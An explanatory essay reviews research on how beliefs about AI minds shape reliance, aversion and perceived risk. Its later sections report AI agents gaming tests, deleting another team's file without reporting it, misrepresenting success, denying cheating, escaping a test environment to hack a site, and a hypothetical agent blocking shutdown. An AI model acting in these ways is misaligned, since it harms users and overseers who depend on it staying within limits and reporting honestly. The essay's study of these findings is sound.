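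In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on a 17-question test of AI literacy rated AI as less capable at seven tasks, from recommending music to piloting a plane. They were also more afraid of its effects on humanity. But they were more likely to say that AI seemed magical or "like wizardry", and they reported more awe. Tully and colleagues conclude that this sense of magic explains why people with lower scores were more interested in AI. The difference in interest was small, at about 0.2 points out of seven for five fewer right answers. The measure of interest also included agreeing that AI would change one's daily life, which people could believe without wanting to use it.

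Another experiment supports the explanation better because it varied the type of task. Less knowledgeable people were keener than more knowledgeable people to use AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour, but less keen to use it for other tasks. Tully and colleagues argue that when people don't know how a machine could predict whether a joke is funny, they imagine that it has a sense of humour. That would be a belief about mind, but their questions about magic did not cover whether AI feels or wants anything. They also measured willingness to use AI rather than whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so we can't tell from the results who was better calibrated.

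Convenience and embarrassment also affect how much people use AI. One of the computer science students Pal and colleagues interviewed knew that AI makes things up but liked consulting it without anyone judging: "I use it way more than I probably should." People may not notice how much they use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did.

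Whether people choose AI also depends on how much they trust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. Those who had less trust in adults, peers and priests were more likely to choose AI. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. Still, a person with a modest opinion of AI could reasonably choose it over someone they trust even less.

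### Why one belief about "AI" cannot fit every system

A belief that is accurate for one AI system may be wrong for another. When a model can decline to answer questions on a test, its guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. This is easy to confuse with the share of its answers that are wrong, but the two can be very different.

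The numbers in the table are invented to show the difference.

| Imaginary model | Correct answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 24 | 29% |
| B | 60 | 10% | 4 | 6% |
| C | 90 | 60% | 6 | 6% |

Someone who believes about 15% of AI answers are wrong would trust model A too much and the other two too little. How far to trust an answer depends on both the model's guessing rate and how many questions it gets right. Model C has the same guessing rate as model A, but it answers so many more questions correctly that its answers are as reliable as model B's.

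The belief that machines have no feelings applies equally to all three models, so it can't help anyone choose between them or decide which answers to check. People may also apply their experience of one system to others. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which a badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

### What beliefs about mind might add

If beliefs about mind matter in their own right, they should still make a difference among people with the same expectations of an AI's ability. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people took more advice if they attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, but not if they attributed more feeling to it, which suggests that any such difference is small. Chen and colleagues' videos about language models affected reliance to some extent, but the study's questions about mental capacities covered both ability and feeling.

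The closest test of calibration is another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. They had 117 people choose whether an AI or a human should solve mathematics problems. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 practice choices with feedback, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each type. On average, giving the AI only the high-school problems would produce 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving it all the problems and 10.1 for giving it none.

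Half of the participants were given an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others were given a "black box" described without reference to humans. The share who gave the AI every problem was 34% with Morgan and 15% with the black box, while the share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box led to a similar drop in the share who gave the AI every problem, but no more people made the best choice, perhaps because many did not realise which problems were harder for people.

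The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI. When the researchers held those expectations constant, people who met Morgan were still about 20 percentage points more likely to give it everything. Seeming human could have an effect beyond perceived ability, but the presentation probably also changed a different belief about ability. People who met Morgan tended to expect that if it was good at one type of problem, it would be good at the other. By the end, people who used the black box no longer linked the two. The phrase "black box" may have warned them not to assume a familiar pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed, but they do not report measuring beliefs about its mind, such as whether it could feel or want anything. In Carter and colleagues' submarine simulator, a humanlike face made no detectable difference to how accurately people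 used advice.

Controlling for beliefs about ability could also hide a real effect of beliefs about mind. Suppose seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people expect it to be right 10 percentage points more often, and this expectation makes them accept 5 percentage points more of its advice. Among people with the same expectations, those who see a mind in the chatbot will accept no more advice than those who don't, even though seeing a mind raised acceptance by 5 points.

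## Reluctance to let a machine without feelings decide

In the experiment on country populations, people who thought ChatGPT was conscious or could feel were no more likely to take its advice. Such beliefs could matter more when a machine decides whether a child should have a dangerous operation, or comforts someone in distress. Many people object to machines in these roles, and some may do so because they believe machines cannot feel.

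### Machines that make life-and-death decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of online volunteers from the United States and Canada. In one, people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 for the human and 2.8 for the program. In another, the average was 3.4 for a committee that decided on prisoners' parole and 1.8 for a computer that did the same job.

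People might be reluctant to let a machine decide because they expect it to decide badly, so later studies told them the outcome. In one story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. People rated the doctor 2.8 and the computer 1.9 when the child died, and 3.4 and 2.7 when he recovered. In a military story, either a colonel or a computer ordered a drone strike on a suspected terrorist. People found both decision-makers more acceptable when the strike succeeded, but the gap between the colonel and the computer did not shrink detectably.

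### Whether the lack of feelings causes the objection

Participants also rated how well the decider could think and how much it could feel. The computers scored between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 5 for thinking, but barely above the minimum of 1 for feeling. The humans scored above 3 for both.

Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, the method that Nahmias and colleagues applied to robots' free will, to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability these ratings could account for. In the story where Jason dies, participants rated the computer 2.84 points lower than the doctor for feeling. Among people who had read about the same decider and gave it the same score for thinking, each extra point for feeling went with about 0.26 more points of acceptability. Multiplying the two gives 0.74 points, most of the 0.9-point gap.

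The table shows the results of all the mediation analyses, in points on the five-point scale. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding. A negative number in the last column means the ratings of thinking and feeling account for more than the whole gap.

| Story | Did the text say the computer lacked compassion? | Gap between human and computer | Part linked to thinking | Part linked to feeling | Remainder |
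|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, outcome not stated | No | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Operation, Jason dies | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Drone strike, children die | Yes | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The same strike | No | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Drone strike, good or bad outcome | Yes | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Operation, Jason recovers | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (not significant) | −0.3 |

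The part linked to feeling was largest in the three studies that told people the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When people weren't told this, they still rated the computer as unfeeling, but the part linked to thinking was larger in two studies out of three. Only the two versions of the failed drone strike can be compared like for like, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Still, people seem to object partly because they doubt that machines can think, and the results don't support the idea that they object mainly because machines are unfeeling.

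Mediation analysis can show that the ratings fit such an explanation, but not that it is true. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a computer, which differ in many ways besides their minds. For example, a hospital can dismiss a doctor, and a court can question one. Ratings of feeling also varied little among people who read about a computer. In the largest drone study, nearly all the variation came from people who read about the colonel, so the estimated link between feeling and acceptability mostly describes how people judge colonels.

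People's disapproval of a decision could also affect how much mind they attribute to the decider. In the same study, people attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.9 against 2.6), although the outcome could not have changed what the decider was able to think or feel.

A supplementary experiment gives better evidence of cause because it directly varied how the colonel's mind was described. Bigman and Gray told 485 people that he had a high or low capacity for thinking and a high or low capacity for feeling. High capacities for thinking and feeling each raised acceptability by about half a point. But a human with a low capacity for feeling is abnormal, and participants may have found the colonel sinister in a way they would not find a computer.

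In *Autonomous Morals*, Young and Monroe (2019) also found that the mind people inferred in an AI predicted how far they accepted its behaviour in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

### What made machines more acceptable

Bigman and Gray also tried to make a machine seem able to feel. Some participants heard a recording of the hospital computer saying in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive recording raised ratings of the computer's ability to feel from 1.1 to 2.0, but ratings of how acceptable it was for the computer to decide rose only from 2.3 to 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

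The experiment was too small to show that feelings don't matter. If each extra point for feeling raises acceptability by 0.26 points, as in the story where Jason dies, the expressive recording should have raised it by only about 0.2. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, which includes both 0.2 and zero. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with emotions may also unsettle people, which would cancel some of the benefit.

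Greater accuracy made a large difference, but only when people could compare the two deciders. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer, compared with 72% when the computer's rate was 95%. Other participants read about only one decider, either a human or a computer, and its success rate had no detectable effect on how acceptable they found it. Ratings of a single decider may therefore reflect who people think is entitled to decide more than who they think will decide well.

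Limiting the machine to advice was also popular. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 4 the computer alone.

### Personal tasks and unusual patients

People are also reluctant to use algorithms for many everyday tasks. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In a shorter article, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that people often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

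This suggests that the belief that machines have no feelings reduces people's use of them only when people also think the task requires feelings. Castelo and colleagues were able to change the second belief. A Boston University summary describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the one that said objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. That advertisement didn't suggest that the algorithm had feelings, but it gave readers a reason to think that the task didn't require them. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues showed that many people think some jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, do require feelings.

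In medicine, a different worry seems to matter. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a comparable human, and would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", which NYU's *Patients trust doctors over medical AI* (2019) defines as the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's unique characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

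An AI's lack of feelings cannot by itself explain why people objected to AI care for themselves but not for others, because the AI lacks feelings whoever the patient is. Yet Bigman and Gray's participants objected to the computer even though they were judging a stranger's treatment. One possible reason is that the computer in their story made a life-and-death decision alone, without anyone's consent.

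The resistance to medical AI was also not absolute. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), a reply to a commentary on their work, Longoni and colleagues stress that people weigh whether a provider is human against other attributes. When participants chose between providers that differed in type, accuracy (81% to 87%) and price ($20 to $60), type mattered most on average, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third. A large enough advantage in accuracy could therefore outweigh the preference for a human.

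De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, sort the main reasons people resist AI into five groups. People may see AI as opaque, emotionless, rigid, too autonomous, or outside the human group. Uniqueness neglect is a worry about rigidity. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resisted medical AI partly because algorithms seemed hard to understand, and partly because they overestimated how well they understood the way human doctors decide.

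The list also suggests that the same lay theory of machines can make people less willing to use them in some roles and more willing in others. Someone who believes that machines have no feelings or will of their own may reject one as a counsellor because it is emotionless, but accept one as a car or a vacuum cleaner because it will do only what it is told.

### Sympathy with an AI label

Labelling the same text as human or AI changes only the reader's belief about its source, whereas comparing a human with a computer changes many things at once. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine such labelling studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by an AI. Those who believed a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading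 it. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped the supposed human.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, it made almost no difference to replies that mainly expressed an understanding of the person's emotions. This fits the surveys in which people credit machines with thinking more readily than with feeling. Many participants chose to wait for a human rather than get an AI reply at once. Some waited even though the human would only read what they had written and not reply, so they cannot have been hoping for better advice.

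Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that the label had much less effect. In the first of two experiments, 641 people rated relationship advice written by humans or by a 2024 version of GPT-4, with a human label, an AI label or no label. The AI's advice averaged 4.1 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.9 when labelled as AI, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Even when labelled as AI, it scored higher than human advice labelled as human (3.6).

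These participants were judging advice to someone else about a possible break-up, whereas Rubin's were reading replies to their own experiences. People may care less about whether the writer has feelings when they aren't seeking comfort themselves. The researchers had also chosen the texts that earlier readers found most human, which could have made the AI label less vivid. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same tension in the wider literature. People tend to rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate the same words lower if they think an AI wrote them, and still prefer empathy from humans.

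Reluctance also depends on the topic. Festor and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had any part in producing it. But in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to factual and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for answers from humans.

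### People who turn to chatbots for support

Many people use AI for emotional support despite any such reluctance. Festor and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of UK citizens said they had done so. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 frequent users through two weeks of diaries, interviews and chat transcripts. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote that the AI is "there whenever I'm in trouble". Most also had fewer social and privacy worries than they would have with a person.

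For these users, a listener that cannot be shocked or gossip may have an advantage over a person. Longoni and colleagues similarly suggest that many patients may prefer an algorithm for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases, though they did not test this.

As with the Colombian students, the choice also depends on who else people could turn to. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) found in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant others.

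Volpato and colleagues also found that the AI's personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage users from remembering that it was a machine trained to converse. People who would say on a questionnaire that chatbots have no feelings may not think about that while talking to one.

### Whether the reluctance is a mistake

The case for calling this reluctance under-reliance is strongest when the outcome is clear and the machine does better. In Bigman and Gray's comparison, 28% of people chose a doctor who failed 25% of the time over a computer that failed 5% of the time. If only the patient's recovery matters, that choice is worse by 20 failures in every 100 cases. Longoni and colleagues also found that people gave less weight to differences in performance when one provider was an AI.

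Some of the reluctance rests on factual beliefs that could be wrong. Castelo and colleagues write that people "mistakenly believe" algorithms lack the abilities subjective tasks require, but this general claim needs to be checked for each task.

The high ratings for GPT-4's relationship advice are some evidence for the claim, but advice that people like is not always good for them. Volpato and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' misleading and flattering replies could reinforce stigma and self-deception in people seeking mental health support. Comparing AI's accuracy for typical and unusual patients would also test the fear that it overlooks unusual ones. If it is less accurate for unusual patients, they have good reason to be wary, and describing the care as "personalised" would remove a justified doubt.

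The label experiments are harder to read as evidence of error. All of Rubin's participants received replies written by AI, so those who saw the AI label were correctly informed. The others rated the replies more highly because they falsely believed a person had written them. If sympathy is valuable partly because someone cares, readers who learn that nobody cared have a reason to value it less, even though the words are the same. This assumes that the AI does not care, which the experiments did not test.

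The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, makes a related argument that does not depend on what AI feels. According to *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026), she argues that sympathy from a person is evidence of where the recipient stands in that person's social world. A friend who stays up to listen will probably help again next week. A chatbot's sympathetic words provide no such evidence because it produces the same words for anyone who asks, so it is reasonable to discount them.

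Apart from accuracy, people may also want a decision-maker who can be held responsible. Giving a human the final say would meet that demand, and it made machines more acceptable to both Bigman and Gray's participants and Longoni's. But it can reduce accuracy. Suppose a doctor and a computer choose between two options, the doctor is right 75% of the time and the computer 95%, and their errors are independent. If the doctor used the computer's advice as well as people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the doctor's accuracy would rise to about 82%, still 13 points below the computer's. Someone who knows this and still wants a doctor to decide is giving up some accuracy for accountability, but it is a factual mistake to assume that the doctor will catch the computer's errors without adding any.

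Making machines seem more able to feel would be a poor remedy for under-reliance. Castelo and colleagues found that doing so increased the use of algorithms for subjective tasks, but seeming to have emotions doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, so people could become just as willing to use a bad one.

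## Whether denying machines goals or feelings lowers perceived AI risk

Believing that machines feel nothing may make someone unwilling to let a computer decide on a child's operation, but it may also reassure them about the risks of AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes people who in 2023 rejected a warning by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, about human extinction. One thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over, because AI systems "don't experience actual emotion". Another wrote that AI "will only do as programed".

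The first answer is a short version of an argument with four premises:

1. AI will do serious harm only if it does so on purpose.
2. Nothing does harm on purpose without a motive.
3. Only something with feelings or wants can have a motive.
4. Machines have no feelings or wants.

If all four are true, AI is not dangerous.

### Harm without a motive

Machines often cause harm by accident, as when the navigation system of the *Royal Majesty* ran the ship aground without any motive. AI agents can also cause a newer kind of accident, in which they complete their task but damage something else along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

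People can misuse AI even if it has no goals of its own, because they supply the motive. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, mentions scammers who clone a child's voice with AI and phone the parents to ask for money.

The argument also fails for harm that looks deliberate, because it uses "want" in two senses. A machine can work towards an outcome without feeling desire for it, as the chess program does when it goes after a queen. The third premise is plausible only if "wants" includes working towards an outcome, and the fourth only if it means felt desire.

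If machines can't feel, they won't harm anyone out of hatred, jealousy or revenge. That is a good reason not to fear the angry robots of science fiction, but it doesn't rule out accidents, misuse, or a system that harms people as a step towards something else.

### Why a system without feelings might resist being switched off

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are.

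Suppose an AI agent has to translate a company's archive by Friday and has a 90% chance of finishing on time if it keeps running. A 20% chance that a technician will switch it off first lowers its overall chance to 72%. The agent could raise that back to 90% by blocking the technician's access, so a system that simply chooses the plan most likely to succeed will do so. The same would be true if the job were designing a vaccine or sorting holiday photographs, because a system can't finish any job while it is switched off. More money, computing power and access to other machines would also help with most jobs.

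To resist being switched off, the agent in this example must compare plans by their consequences, have a way to block the technician, and have nothing in its objective or training that counts against doing so. It doesn't need to fear being switched off. A chess program's only options are chess moves, so it doesn't resist its owner. A developer can also train an agent to accept being switched off, and then the 18 percentage points it would gain by resisting may not matter.

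The example therefore shows only that a machine without feelings could resist human control. How likely this is depends on how often real systems meet these conditions and how reliably training prevents the behaviour.

### "It only does what it is programmed to do"

The claim that AI only does what it is programmed to do is true if it means that a computer runs its software. But it is a reason to think AI is safe only if it means that the system does what its developers or users intended. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Sometimes the model scores well by doing something they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair.

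The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, in December 2026. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal's report.

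Other tests have also found AI models cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Vaid told some agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could copy a teammate's cheating, 33% of these agents cheated.

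A more serious case happened outside any simulation. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems do only what people intend. They are weaker evidence about how often things go wrong in everyday use, because test designers choose situations that allow and encourage cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them, or about 170 sessions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation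 group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, but a list of known cases can't be used to calculate a rate.

The Gray Swan results also partly support people who expect AI to stay under control. One model cheated in 63% of runs and another in fewer than 1%, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of making agents capable, and developers can apparently do a great deal to reduce it. Control would still be incomplete, because a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day with the best model would get about 80 cases of cheating. A model might also behave better in a test because it recognises the test.

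### Whether tools are dangerous only through their users

A sceptic can argue that AI is a tool, and that tools are dangerous only because of the people who make or use them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes an AI expert who thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another expert wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

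This reply may mean that AI does harm only when somebody intends harm. The agent that deleted another team's file is a counterexample, since it was only asked to free up space. The reply may instead mean that whenever AI does harm, someone was careless, perhaps the developer who trained it badly or the manager who gave it too much access. That claim is much easier to defend, but it is hardly reassuring. Engineers still need to know which bridges are likely to collapse, even though bridges collapse only because of what people did or failed to do.

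Tests can help show whether people can control an AI system, which is a separate question from whether a person is ultimately responsible for it. If AI is a tool in the reassuring sense, clear instructions and ordinary care should be enough to prevent unwanted behaviour, and an agent that meets a restriction should stop or ask for help. If AI is more like an agent with goals of its own, some systems will look for a way round the restriction, and better planning will make them more successful at it. Researchers could give increasingly capable agents harmless jobs, honest users and a clear boundary, and count how often they cross it. They could also check whether agents avoid being switched off when staying on would help them finish the job.

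Vaid's experiments are a small step in this direction. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labeled as rejected. However, the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. If cheating always increased with ability, these companies' models should not have done so well. Neither result settles what would happen with much more capable systems, which most of the disagreement about extinction is about.

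### How many people give this reason

A flawed argument affects public opinion only if people rely on it. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 US users of Prolific whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, which says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents then explained their answers in their own words. About 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted the explanations from these 342 people into themes, where one explanation could fall under several.

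| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

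The argument that AI poses little risk because it lacks motives mostly falls under the theme "not capable", which contains only about 17 people. Some of them made a different argument, that AI was not intelligent enough. Answers such as "It will only do as programed" fall under human control, as does the view that governments will regulate AI. Even counting every answer under both themes and assuming no overlap, the argument would come from only about 4% of the sample.

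But people don't always write down everything they believe. Respondents had to explain themselves briefly, and the statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which invited them to say that other dangers were worse. Someone who takes it for granted that computers want nothing may not think it worth mentioning. If half of the 342 thought AI was harmless because it wants nothing, but only one in ten of those wrote it down, the researchers would have counted 17 people, the same number they found. They also counted only what an answer explicitly stated, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

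The reasons people give can also overstate how much a belief influenced them. Rethink Priorities point out that people may not know why they disagree and may invent a reason afterwards. Someone who dislikes alarming news might reject a warning about AI first and then justify it with a familiar claim about machines, in which case correcting the claim would not change their mind.

A better survey would ask everyone, including people who agreed with the statement, whether machines can want anything and whether a machine would need to want something to be dangerous. The second question is essential because a person who says no to both denies that machines have motives but doesn't dismiss the risk for that reason.

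### An assistant that acts on its own, or feels

Only an experiment can show whether beliefs about machines having goals or feelings change how dangerous people think AI is. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports three pilot studies with 374 people and four experiments with 2,702, all US adults on Prolific.

In the pilots, the researchers first asked people what autonomy and sentience meant. People associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. When another group ranked specific abilities, free will appeared under both concepts. The researchers then tested their descriptions on a third group.

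Participants in the experiments read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and summarises information. The autonomous version turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing mathematics. The non-autonomous version stayed off until somebody turned it on. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient version felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

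Afterwards, people rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three questions measured perceived threat, for example whether robots and AIs may harm future generations. Three others measured support for bans on advanced developments such as AI-enhanced humans.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both traits, so Corion had both, one or neither. The table shows how much each description raised people's answers, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

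| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived threat | Sentience: perceived threat | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | Not varied | No reliable effect | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | +0.32 | Not varied | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

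Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as slightly more threatening in all three experiments that tested it. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and much smaller in the largest one. The description never had a detectable effect on support for bans, although people who saw more threat tended to favour bans more (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58).

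Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived threat when the description didn't mention autonomy, but not when it did. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people told only that Corion could feel assumed it could also act on its own. This fits the second experiment, where describing Corion as sentient raised its autonomy rating by about 37 points out of 100. A machine that feels may therefore frighten people mainly because they expect it to act independently. But the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers note that news about AI could also have changed people's reactions.

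Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does, but the evidence comes mainly from their third experiment. In the first two, the effects were about the same size, and in the fourth, the effect of autonomy was so small that it may not have differed from that of sentience. They also report that sentience had the larger effect on average across all their measures, but those measures include ratings of Corion's own mind, which a description of its feelings would naturally raise.

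The version of Corion with neither capacity comes closest to the lay theory that machines have no feelings or goals. Pauketat and colleagues predicted that people would find this version the least threatening, but the prediction failed in both experiments that tested it. In the largest experiment, they found no reliable difference in perceived threat between any two of the four versions.

People's real beliefs about AI could have a larger effect than these experiments found. The experiments changed what participants thought about one fictional assistant, then measured how threatening they found AI in general. The assistant chose to read about wind, which is not very alarming. Someone who came to believe that *all* AI systems could choose their own goals might react much more strongly. The questionnaire also asked about bans on unusual technologies, so the results are weak evidence about support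 for ordinary regulation.

An earlier experiment by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found a broader reaction to robots. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, describing robots as autonomous made people see them as a greater threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. It also increased support for halting robotics research, which is hard to reconcile with the later results on bans. The results may differ because a robot can physically hurt someone or take a job, while Corion mostly processes information.

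### Experts who expect AI to remain a tool

Field surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives". Those who agreed also tended to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Industry professionals agreed with the tool statement more than academics did, and safety researchers agreed least.

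The argument from missing motives would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the experts reasoned that way. Someone who already thinks the risk is low may find it natural to describe AI as a tool. The statement is also ambiguous, because an expert could agree with it and still expect AI agents to pursue their assigned tasks very persistently.

People who see AI as a tool can still think its risks deserve concern. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 37% and 77% add up to 114%, at least 14% must have agreed with both statements, if everyone answered both. These respondents may have been thinking of accidents and misuse.

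Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 29% held the tool view, compared with 41% of the others. But the better-informed group had only about 23 people, so the difference could easily have arisen by chance. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its risks.

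The survey has other weaknesses. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The survey also came before the 2026 agent tests, which may have changed some experts' minds.

### What people worry about

Many people worry about AI even though few think today's AI can feel, which suggests that most do not reason from "machines feel nothing" to "machines are harmless". Travis M. reports that in an October 2025 survey of 403 people in the United States, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. The Sentience Institute's November 2026 survey found that people had become more worried about AI but were no more likely than in 2021 to think that some current AI was sentient.

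The Clearer Thinking participants also rated their concern about 16 specific problems. They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. All three involve people using AI against other people, which doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. Participants were less concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost everything. The possibility that AI itself might suffer came last by a clear margin, and was the only problem with average concern below "somewhat concerned".

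Fear of machines taking over also seems to be common among people who don't think AI can feel. Pauketat and colleagues cite the 2023 AIMS survey, in which 48% of US adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 20% thought that any existing AI was sentient. So at least 28% considered extinction likely without saying that sentient AI already existed, though some may have expected it to arrive later.

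Concern about AI becoming too powerful is older than today's chatbots. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for their 2019 paper *Scary Robots*. When asked about computers becoming more powerful than humans, 45% were concerned and 7% were excited. About as many, 51%, were concerned that people would rely too much on machines and that machines would replace them at work and in relationships.

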